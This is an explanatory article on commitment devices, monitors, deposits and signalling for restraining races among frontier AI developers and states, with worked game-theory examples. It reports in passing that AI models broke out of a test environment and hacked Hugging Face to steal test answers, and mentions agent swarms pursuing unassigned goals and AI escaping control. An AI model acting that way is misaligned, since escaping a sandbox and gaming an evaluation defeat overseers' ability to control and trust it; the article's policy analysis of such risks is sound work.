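# Third-party commitment devices for restraining AI races

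## Why rivals in an AI race cannot simply promise to slow down

A commitment device is an arrangement that a person, company or state makes now so that it will later lose something by breaking a promise, or be unable to break it. A third-party commitment device relies on an outsider, such as an inspector who monitors the promiser, a court that judges whether the promise was kept, or a trustee who holds money that the promiser loses by breaking it. Governments have used such outsiders to limit weapons and supervise banks, and industries such as nuclear power and chemicals have set up their own. Most proposals to use these devices for artificial intelligence date from 2025 and 2026.

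Those proposals concern competition among frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, and their Chinese competitors are not far behind. Several of these companies' leaders now say publicly that the technology is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe, which raises the question of why they don't just agree to slow down.

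### The race as a payoff table

The usual explanation is that rivals face a prisoner's dilemma, as in the Axios headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In a prisoner's dilemma, two parties would both do better if both cooperated than if both refused, but each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. Suppose companies A and B must each decide whether to slow down or speed up over the coming year. The illustrative numbers below rank the four outcomes for each company from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

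| | B slows down | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A speeds up** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Two rival companies keep their places in the market whether both slow down or both speed up, but slowing down gives safety research time to catch up, while speeding up increases the risk of disaster. Each is tempted to speed up while the other slows down, which gives it a payoff of 4 and its rival a payoff of 1. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that every week one company holds back gives a rival time to release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers.

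If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing down and 4 by speeding up. If B speeds up, A gets 1 by slowing down and 2 by speeding up. A therefore does better by speeding up whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both speed up and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing down. A promise between the two chief executives to slow down doesn't help, because it doesn't change any of the numbers in the table.

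Real companies compete repeatedly, and in a repeated game the threat of retaliation can sometimes keep both sides cooperating without a third party. But each side has to notice quickly when the other speeds up, and the contest has to last long enough for retaliation to hurt. Neither condition is safe to assume in an AI race. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. And if AI systems do much of the work of building better AI systems, a secret lead of a few months may widen until the other side can no longer retaliate.

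The table also assumes a disputable level of danger. Suppose speeding up alone is so risky that its value falls from 4 to 2.5. Each company then prefers to slow down if the other does, and speeds up only out of fear that the other won't. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries similarly. Winning safely is worth 1, and the loss from a superintelligence escaping control may be greater than that. For some values of danger and advantage, both countries want to pause and are held back only by the fear of being cheated. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces a game by Domingos and Han that is more favourable to racing. In each round, two unsafe companies earn 2.0 apiece and two safe ones only 1.0, but the winner risks a setback at the end if it was unsafe. A company in that position that thinks the final risk is small faces no dilemma, because it would rather race. A commitment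 device can only help rivals who both already want a slowdown and can't get one.

### Temptation and distrust

Even where the wish is there, two separate problems stand in the way, and they need different cures.

One obstacle is that the promiser may later be tempted to break the promise. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The philosopher Jon Elster made this the standard picture of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Economists study a related problem called time inconsistency, in which a plan that is best when someone makes it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave an example in 1977. A government doesn't want houses on a flood plain, so it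 announces that it will never build flood defences there. People foresee that defences will be worth the money once houses are standing, so they build the houses, and the government then builds the defences. The government breaks its word even though its goals stay the same throughout, whereas Ulysses's values change when he hears the song.

AI companies have made if-then commitments, which are promises to apply stated safeguards, or to stop, if a model reaches a stated capability. A company would have to keep such a promise just when it has its most valuable product yet and its rivals are close behind. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that several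 outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's own safety policy, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI, which was responsible for judging whether its models had crossed the threshold, had not confirmed whether they had.

Companies do sometimes hold back. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks amid alarm at its agents' behaviour. This is decent evidence that a company can pause for two weeks at some expense, but much weaker evidence that it could pause for a year.

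The other problem is distrust. Even if A would never break its promise, B could not be sure of that. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that the power to influence an opponent can depend on the power to bind oneself. One of his examples is the legal right to be sued. A firm that no one could sue would find it hard to borrow or sign a contract, because its partners could not enforce its promises in court. Being open to lawsuits limits the firm's freedom, but it lets the firm make promises that others will act on.

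A board of directors could secretly restrict what its managers can do, much as Ulysses needed only his crew to tie him to the mast. That might solve the problem of temptation, but the rival would keep racing because it wouldn't know about the restriction. To overcome distrust, the rival has to be able to see the restriction and verify that it will hold. A sacrifice made up front also persuades a rival differently from a penalty that applies only if a promise is broken.

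### The parts of a commitment device

Suppose two bakers in a village would both like Sundays off. If only one opened, that baker would take the other's customers and earn an extra 200 euros, so both stay open. Each then deposits 1,000 euros with a notary for a year.

The bakers' agreement has a rule that neither sells bread on a Sunday. A rule to "respect the spirit of Sunday" would be useless, since nobody could say when a baker had broken it. The trigger, the observable event that brings the penalty into force, is a Sunday sale. The monitor is the notary's clerk, who walks past both shops at irregular hours. The stake is the deposit, and the enforcer is the notary, who already holds the money and will give it to the village school if the clerk reports a sale. Under the exit terms, the bakers get their deposits back after a year, or at once if a supermarket opens nearby and starts selling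 bread on Sundays. The supermarket provision is an escape clause, a term that releases the promisers under stated conditions.

Whether the arrangement works depends partly on the gain from breaking the rule (*G*), the deposit (*F*), and the chance that the clerk catches a breach (*p*). A baker who cares only about the expected sum of money profits from cheating when *G* is greater than *p* × *F*. If the gain is 200 and the deposit is 1,000, the clerk must catch more than one breach in five to deter cheating. The same calculation applies to A and B if the numbers in their table are read as amounts of money. Speeding up earns a company 1 more whatever its rival does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1), so slowing down becomes the better choice once the expected penalty exceeds 1.

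But if the village turns into a resort and a lone bakery can make 2,000 euros on a Sunday, even a clerk who never misses a sale can't keep the bakeries to their agreement. In AI this is called the power shift problem. The gain from breaking a promise, *G*, may grow so large that a penalty set today no longer deters. Designing a device for AI is hard largely because nobody knows how large *G* will be in two years.

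A device can also fail because one part is missing, even if the others work. Rodriguez describes a case with a monitor but no enforcer. The researchers who ran the safety tests on Astra told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. She also describes an escape clause that is too broad. In 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to allow for relaxing its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause is reasonable in principle, since no company would agree to hold back while its rivals went ahead, but OpenAI itself decides when this one applies.

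Rival AI companies would struggle to enforce a promise to slow down by themselves. If they held each other's deposits, each would profit from falsely accusing the other of breaking the promise. Inspecting each other would also be a serious problem, because an inspector would need to see the training methods that a company most wants to hide from its rivals. An outsider bound to secrecy could inspect both companies and tell each only whether the other is following the rule. The outsider could also start the slowdown for every company at once, so that none has to go first. Nolan's experts similarly say that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

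The notary is not a complete solution, though. Someone has to pay the clerk, and a clerk who hopes for free bread may start to overlook sales. This is capture, in which a monitor comes to serve those it oversees. Agreements between states are harder still, because two governments have no notary above them with the power to keep their money.

### The calls for pacing in 2026

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not ask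 anyone to slow down yet.

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 names by August 2. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. It reprints an early count in which the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff, with SpaceXAI absent. So the statement had most support at the company that was already keenest on the idea, and it was remarkable for the seniority of its signatories. Its mildness helped to attract them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, complained that it understated the danger.

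Six weeks later, Amodei went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in the Hugging Face attack a swarm of AI agents pursued a goal that nobody had given them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order.

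1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government help, because antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors.
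3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as they can verify compliance. The New Indian Express lists four levels of ambition for this step, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause.

The first step of Amodei's plan adds a monitor to the kind of agreement the bakers made, and he calls this step the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable. He looks to the state for enforcement. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him as writing that regulation of all US frontier companies would be the most effective method, since it also covers those unwilling to cooperate. Chinese projects are in the supermarket's position. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes Amodei's warning that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because beyond that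 point Chinese projects would pull ahead.

Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the essay's direction, though Hassabis said the details still needed work. Altman promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, and said the next day that companies needn't wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law before starting. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know the proposal had been a bid for regulatory capture. The American Conservative similarly argued that strict rules would burden newcomers more than Anthropic. It also said that METR, the evaluator Amodei names, gets part of its funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic.

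Governments were less receptive. On September 14 President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and said that efforts to restrain the technology pleased only China, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Altman had just said that the companies would need their government's help with international coordination. China's foreign ministry objected the same day to a different part of Amodei's essay, his call for the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, which would protect the American lead and so leave more room to slow down. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson who called this kind of talk fearmongering that would only disrupt global governance of AI. The measure meant to give the United States room to slow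 down thus gave Beijing a reason to distrust the offer. Amodei has since published a second essay, reviewed in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that names five elements he considers the minimum for effective AI legislation.

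## What makes a promise credible

The bakers' calculation assumed that the notary would hand over the deposit once the clerk reported a sale. It also left out what a baker would lose if the other baker gave up on the agreement. A calculation for AI companies needs to include both the probability that the third party hands over the deposit and the loss to a company if the other gives up on the agreement.

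### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a company has promised its rivals to hold back a large training run. As with the bakers, *G* is the gain from cheating, *p* the chance of detection and *F* the forfeit. The new terms are *q*, the chance that the enforcer acts on a detected breach, and *V*, the value to the company of its rivals' continued cooperation, including their own restraint. A company that keeps its promise keeps *V*. A company that breaks it gains *G*, but with probability *p* × *q* it loses both *F* and *V*. The two choices are therefore worth:

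- keeping the promise: *V*
- breaking the promise: *G* + *V* − *p* × *q* × (*F* + *V*)

Keeping it is at least as good when

*p* × *q* × (*F* + *V*) ≥ *G*

Economists reason about crime in the same way. For example, a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction amounts to an expected punishment of $100 (Stigler, 1974, *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*).

If *G* is $10 billion, *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.4, the company expects punishment for only one breach in five, so *F* and *V* must total at least $50 billion. Doubling *q* to 0.8 halves the required total. If *q* is 0.1, meaning the enforcer acts on only one detected breach in ten, the required total rises to $200 billion.

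The speed of detection matters too. Suppose the $10 billion is the gain from a year of secret training, and the monitor inspects at the end of the year. If the monitor inspected after three months instead, the gain by then would be only $2.5 billion, and after two years it would be $20 billion. The table gives the sum of *F* and *V* needed in each case, in billions of dollars, with *p* still at 0.5.

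| Chance that the enforcer acts (*q*) | Inspection after 3 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.25 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 12.5 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 200 | 400 |

With *q* at 0.4, inspecting every three months instead of every year cuts the sum from $50 billion to $12.5 billion. With annual inspections, an enforcer who always acted would cut it only to $20 billion. The quarterly figure assumes that a quick inspection is as thorough as a slow one. If each quarterly inspection had only a one-in-eight chance of finding the breach, the sum would be back at $50 billion. The figures for long delays are probably too low, because they assume that the gain from cheating accumulates at a steady rate. If AI speeds up the work on its own successors, and the second year of cheating is worth three times as much as the first, the gain over two years is $40 billion and the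 sum needed is $200 billion.

Rivals can stop cooperating without waiting for the enforcer. If the monitor tells them about a breach directly, the company loses *V* with probability *p* instead of *p* × *q*. With *V* at $10 billion and the original one-year figures, this lowers the required forfeit from $40 billion to $25 billion.

A monitor that wrongly reports honest companies raises the sum needed to deter cheating. Stigler points out that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because obeying the law then gives people less protection from punishment. Suppose the monitor wrongly reports an honest company one time in ten. Cheating then raises the chance of a report from 0.1 to 0.5, instead of from zero to 0.5, and the sum needed rises from $50 billion to $62.5 billion.

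Stigler argues against making every penalty enormous, because a thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars might as well take $5,000. Likewise, a company that would forfeit everything for a slightly oversized training run has no reason not to do a much larger one. He also argues that an enforcement agency needs incentives as well as a mandate. The US Federal Trade Commission reported that in fiscal 1966 it had inspected 12,625 plants to check the labelling of furs and textiles, and had settled 213 cases. Those figures measure the agency's activity, but not whether the labels had become more truthful.

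### Costs that bind and costs that inform

Meeting this condition deals with the temptation to break the promise, but a rival also has to believe that it is met. The rival can read the size of a deposit in a contract, but it can only guess at *G*, which depends on how close the other company is to a breakthrough and how badly it wants to win. The promiser can therefore make the promise more expensive to break or do something that reveals what it wants. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, says that scholars of international relations had often confused commitment with signalling until James Fearon separated them.

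Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, describes two ways to make a promise credible, which he calls tying hands and sinking costs. A president who publicly vows to defend an ally ties her hands, because voters may punish her if she backs down. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost. A president who mobilises troops sinks a cost, because the money is gone whether or not the country fights. In the pure case, a sunk cost does not change whether the country would rather fight or back down, so it persuades an opponent only if a country that cared less would not have spent the money.

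In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this brings a greater risk of war. Real signals seldom fit only one kind. Slantchev (2005) points out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilising troops costs money and also makes victory more likely, which changes the later choice of whether to fight. In his model, which includes both effects, leaders can bluff.

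Fearon's two types of cost differ in when they fall and whether they depend on the sender's later actions. The sender bears a sunk cost now, whatever it does later, but bears a tied-hands cost later, and only if it breaks its word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that this leaves out the other two combinations.

| | The sender pays whatever it does later | The final cost depends on what the sender does later |
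|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk cost: building a nuclear base in an ally's territory | Reducible cost: building bomb shelters, which make a later war less costly |
| **Paid later** | Installment cost: staffing and guarding the base for years | Tied hands: a public vow that a leader would suffer for breaking |

Reducible costs may explain why some small gestures persuade. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, Soviet intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. These preparations would not have helped the United States win a war, but they would have reduced the harm to Americans. Khrushchev received the report just before he wrote the letter proposing a peaceful settlement.

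Quek tested the four types on 1,707 American adults in 2017. Each participant read that country X had threatened war over a piece of territory, at a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat. With sunk costs, the average rating was 3.42 at a cost of 0, 2.99 at 2 and 4.27 at 10. Tied hands and installment costs showed a similar pattern, with threats no more credible at a cost of 2 than at 0. Only reducible costs raised the rating at each step, from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95.

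This is modest evidence in favour of deposits. When the cost is zero, all four kinds of signal are identical, yet the free threats scored from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on how Quek described them, a wider spread than the effect of a high-cost sunk-cost signal. A high-cost tied-hands signal, at 4.91, also scored almost as high as a high-cost reducible one. Politicians do respond to such signals, at least in surveys. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, found that both of Fearon's types affected how members of the Israeli parliament judged a country's resolve, though how credible members found them varied with their views on foreign policy. The historical record is less encouraging. Quek cites Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that audience costs had played a crucial part in any of them.

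CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied Quek's scheme to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It counts public commitments to test models as tied hands, investment in testing facilities as a sunk cost, continuing checks on how data centres use their chips as an installment cost, and work on more interpretable models as a reducible cost. The last example fits only loosely, since a company may recover what it spends on interpretable models whether or not it restrains itself. A clearer example of a reducible cost is a deposit that the company gets back only if it keeps its promise.

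### Why restraint is harder to promise than war

Nearly all of this research concerns threats, but a company that offers to slow down is offering reassurance. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that states find it systematically harder to show that they are harmless than that they are willing to fight.

Promises are harder to believe than threats partly because power shifts. A rising state that threatens war will become more willing to fight as it grows stronger, so others can take the threat seriously. But a rising state that cooperates may do so only because it is still weak. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s, which had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the international order. American observers knew that even a hostile China would have behaved the same way, because cooperation kept its economy growing and kept the United States from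 trying to contain it. China could therefore do little to reassure them.

Honest states also take a greater risk when they show restraint than when they show resolve. A country that means to fight loses nothing by vowing to do so, and it can use the weapons it buys. A peaceful country that disarms to prove its good intentions becomes more vulnerable to everyone else, as does an AI company that stops a training run while a third company carries on. Honest parties may therefore offer only small gestures, which dishonest ones can copy without giving up much.

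Motives are also hard to read. A state has good reason to admit which disputes it would fight over, since it wants concessions on those. But if it wants to seem harmless, it has good reason to claim that its aggressive acts concern something its rival doesn't care about. An AI company's pause would be similarly ambiguous, since rivals could attribute it to caution, a shortage of chips or a failed experiment.

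Audience costs are also less dependable for promises of restraint, because many voters would not mind if their government broke a promise to a foreign adversary and gained by it. Experimental results are mixed. Yoder cites some experiments that found weaker audience costs for assurances than for threats, and others that found none. *Demonstrating Restraint*, a February 2026 paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals about AI, cites a 2025 survey experiment from which Takei concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible.

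### A model of a promise not to dominate

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), by researchers at the policy institutes GovAI and IAPS, examines how the United States could credibly promise not to use a decisive strategic advantage from AI to destroy another country's sovereignty. Such an advantage would be the lasting ability to get its way by any form of power. Patell and Guest doubt that this will be technically possible, but another government might believe that American AI will provide it. If that government expected the United States to use the advantage to destroy its sovereignty, it might attack first.

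The model has two countries. Country A is about to gain the advantage and is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a costly signal. Country B sees it and either goes to war at once or waits. If B waits, A gains the advantage and then decides whether to dominate B.

In an illustrative version of the model, war lowers each side's payoff by 10. If A dominates B, B loses 200, while A gains 100 if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained. If A leaves B alone, both get 0.

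Suppose A promises not to dominate B and accepts a penalty *F* that it pays only if it breaks the promise. If an aggressive A would gain 100 from domination, a penalty of 60 would still leave it with a net gain of 40, so it would break the promise. A penalty of 120 would leave it with a net loss of 20, so it would keep the promise and B could safely wait. In general, both kinds of country keep the promise only if *F* is at least as large as the gain from domination, *G*. This is the same condition as for the AI companies when detection and enforcement are certain and *V* is zero.

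B can't tell from the promise whether A is aggressive or restrained, because an aggressive A would make the same promise to avoid a war. But if the penalty for breaking it is large enough, B doesn't need to know. Patell and Guest found one exception, in which an aggressive country would rather fight immediately than either keep the promise, because it is so afraid of leaving its advantage unused, or break it, because the penalty is so large.

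Sunk costs fail to make a promise credible in this model. A restrained A will pay at most 10 to prevent a war in which it would lose 10. An aggressive A will pay up to 110, because preventing the war also lets it gain 100 by dominating B. So an aggressive country can match anything a restrained one is willing to spend. Once it has paid, it still gains 100 more by dominating B than by leaving B alone. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since both kinds of country pay them whatever they do.

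Reducible costs can make a promise credible. Quek's example is bomb shelters, whose cost a country recoups if it fights. Patell and Guest reverse this, so that a country gets its money back if it doesn't dominate its rival. The obvious way to arrange this is a deposit with a third party. Like a tied-hands penalty, the deposit has to be at least as large as the gain from domination, but it doesn't rely on voters or foreign governments being willing and able to punish the country afterwards. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs one of the more promising kinds of signal, though governments have hardly any experience of using them for this purpose.

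### When power or intentions change

The power shift problem, which the bakers faced when their village became a resort, also threatens promises between countries. Patell and Guest add that the penalty for breaking a promise may shrink while the gain from breaking it grows. A financial penalty that seems huge today could be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed, and a country that no longer needs other states has little reason to fear their disapproval.

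For the company in the first example, the shift could change several terms at once. Suppose the gain from cheating grows from $10 billion to $100 billion, and the enforcer becomes half as likely to act because the company is now too important to punish. The sum of *F* and *V* needed to deter cheating rises from $50 billion to $1,000 billion. Meanwhile, *V* may fall, since a company far ahead of its rivals cares less about whether they cooperate.

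Patell and Guest describe a second difficulty, the type shift problem. A country that is sincerely restrained today may elect a more aggressive government, or the same leaders may change their minds once domination is within reach. Suppose B is sure that A is restrained now, but sees a chance *t* that A will turn aggressive before gaining its advantage. B then loses 200 × *t* on average if it waits, and 10 if it goes to war. B waits only if *t* is no more than 10/200, or 5%.

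Whether a type shift, in which a more aggressive government comes to power, breaks a tied-hands promise depends on the size of the penalty, *F*. If *F* is large enough to restrain even the most aggressive future government, the promise holds no matter who comes to power. Type shift is a serious problem for promises that rest on the character of the people making them, and for penalties large enough to restrain today's leaders but not their successors. In principle, the solution is to make the penalty large enough to restrain the worst successor one can foresee, but that makes it even harder to get today's leaders to agree to it.

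### Removing the option altogether

Patell and Guest also consider foreclosure guarantees, which make domination very difficult or impossible rather than expensive. A country could guarantee that its AI systems lack certain capabilities, such as designing revolutionary weapons. Or it could build systems that have these capabilities but refuse to use them for domination, even when their operators ask. If rivals were sure of such a guarantee, they wouldn't have to worry that a large enough gain would tempt the country to seek domination, because it would no longer have that option.

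It is difficult to make a rival sure that a promise will hold. Nobody yet knows how to build an AI system that reliably refuses certain requests, and anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can cheaply train many of its refusals away. A rival would also have to confirm that the systems it knows about are safe and that no others exist. Ruling out other systems would mean accounting for every data centre in the country, which could require invasive tracking of chips.

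Even a reliable guarantee might cover too little. An AI system that refuses to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that human engineers turn into weapons, and blocking all research with military uses would sacrifice much of the benefit of powerful AI. The system could also help build a successor that lacks the guarantee. Patell and Guest consider requiring each system to refuse to work on any successor that lacks the same restriction. But developers may need to change a system's goals to fix mistakes, and this scheme would deliberately make some goals resistant to change, so whoever set those goals could also lock in bad principles.

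A ban on large training runs is a more modest version of the same idea, because a company can't misuse a model it never trained. It requires fewer predictions about how an AI system will behave, but someone still has to check that nobody is training in secret.

### How much reassurance is enough

Complete reassurance may be impossible, but Patell and Guest argue that it is often unnecessary. Other governments will not be certain that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will gain one, or that the United States would use it against them. Each doubt reduces the harm they expect from waiting.

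Suppose B thinks there is a 40% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that A will get it if so, and a 50% chance that A would then dominate B. Waiting therefore carries a 10% chance of losing 200, an expected loss of 20, so B prefers a war with a loss of 10. If A's promises convince B that the chance of domination once A has the advantage is only 20%, the expected loss from waiting falls to 8. B then waits, even though it still doesn't fully trust A.

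On this view, several weak measures together could be enough to prevent a war. Patell and Guest suggest, among other things, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how American AI systems should behave, and giving Congress more say over first strikes. The measures may need to last only until the other side catches up. Patell and Guest acknowledge that they can also backfire, because a government that announces special rules for weapons developed with AI may convince its rivals that it is about to have such weapons.

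Yoder likewise thinks that partly credible signals remain possible when power is shifting, and suggests that the worried side can help produce them. If a declining state applies limited containment no matter what its rival does, a hostile rival has less to gain from pretending to be friendly, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of friendly intentions. A company could do something similar by continuing some of its research during a joint slowdown, though its rivals might see that as cheating.

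### From states to companies

The argument about sunk costs applies to companies with little change. A company that secretly plans to race ahead gains more from its rivals' restraint than an honest one does, so it has at least as much reason to pay for visible signs of caution. Rivals should therefore infer little from a large safety budget, particularly since safety research can also improve products.

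The argument about partial reassurance applies less well to AI companies. It works for states because the alternative to waiting is war, which is terrible even for the side that starts it. A distrustful AI company only has to speed up again. If B loses 1 instead of 10 by acting on its suspicion, and everything else stays the same, it will tolerate only a 0.5% chance of being dominated instead of 5%. A company that believes racing could end in catastrophe will tolerate a higher chance, because it also expects to lose more by speeding up. Among companies less worried about catastrophe, small doubts could end an agreement.

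Companies have an advantage over states because governments and courts can enforce a penalty against them. Patell and Guest's country may outgrow everyone who could punish it, whereas a company with a large lead still needs electricity, staff and permission to operate. That could make *q* much higher for a company, provided the authorities are willing to act. But a company cannot forfeit more than it owns, so if *G* is large enough, no fine would deter it. Losing its licence or chips, or personal liability for its executives, might still do so.

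Type shift may be a bigger problem for companies than for states. A company can change hands or replace its chief executive within days. Its investors and customers may want restraint no more than hawkish voters do, and could reward it for breaking a promise to a competitor. Its employees may be a better source of audience costs, since researchers who signed the July statement on pacing could leave a company that broke its word.

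An American company's promise will do little to reassure Beijing unless the US government backs it. Washington could buy or take over capabilities that the company had promised not to exploit, and in 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Foreign governments may also think a company's ties to Washington are stronger than they are. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program played the board game Go at a superhuman level, as an extension of American state power.

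## Formal models of AI races with binding agreements

The calculations so far have treated the gain from cheating, *G*, as given. In a race, it depends on how many rivals there are, how close together they are and what they know about each other. Economists, political scientists and computer scientists have built models that derive the temptation to cheat from these factors. Adding an agreement or an enforcer to the models shows what each would have to do.

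### Cutting safety to win

Much of the later work builds on a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

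Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by going below *s* − *d*. Winning is therefore worth just under *s* − *d* to the second team, while losing is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The second team gives up only if the leader's safety is no higher than *d*/*e*. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and disaster is as likely as success. If the teams are exactly level, both abandon safety.

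The table gives the chance of disaster according to the paper's formulas, with *µ* at 2.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more rivals and more enmity make the race more dangerous, as expected. Surprisingly, so does teams knowing how they compare. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and teams that know they are close try to win by taking fewer precautions than their rivals.

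Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements only briefly, as a way out of this trap, but one is easy to add to their model. If an enforcer holds every team to full safety and teams know their own capabilities, the rule removes the disaster without changing who wins, because the most capable team wins either way. Every team should want to sign before it knows who is ahead. Once a team knows it is behind, it gains nothing by signing if its enmity is 1, because it gets 0 whether the leader succeeds or fails. Two level teams would also have a strong incentive to cheat, since each has a one-in-two chance of a success worth 1 and could make winning almost certain by cutting its safety very slightly. To deter this, the expected penalty would have to be worth at least half a successful AI project, and the inspectors would have to notice tiny cuts.

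All this assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that assumption for a race between two states, so that a lead only improves the odds, by an amount that depends on how decisive small leads are. A lead of 0.5 in *c* − *s* gives a 62% chance of winning when the decisiveness parameter is 1, and 99% when it is 10. States that learn each other's capabilities may cut more corners if they find that they are close, and fewer if they find that they are far apart. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so it is usually safer for capabilities to be public than private. They cite Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

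*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms also find it harder to sustain pacing when capabilities are hidden. Where a small lead could decide the race, a third party may therefore do best to tell rivals only whether everyone is complying with an agreement.

### Punishing risk-taking or broken pledges

An enforcer also has to decide whom to punish. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) compares punishing everyone who takes risks with punishing only those who promised not to.

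In their simulation, pairs of developers from a population of 100 compete over an average of 100 rounds. Working safely costs 1 a round and moves a developer forward one step, while working unsafely costs nothing and moves it forward 1.5 steps in their main example. The two share a market worth 4 a round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish takes a prize of 10,000. A developer that worked unsafely throughout may suffer a disaster and lose everything it earned. Over time, developers copy the strategies of those that earn more.

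The prize matters far more than the market. It is worth 50 a round to each of two safe developers and 75 to each of two unsafe ones, when spread over the rounds it takes to win and before allowing for disasters. A lone unsafe developer gets 150 a round, and its safe rival gets nothing. If the chance of disaster is 50%, two unsafe developers average 37.5 each, less than the 50 they would get if both were safe, but a lone unsafe developer averages 75. The two therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, which occurs only in the middle row of the table.

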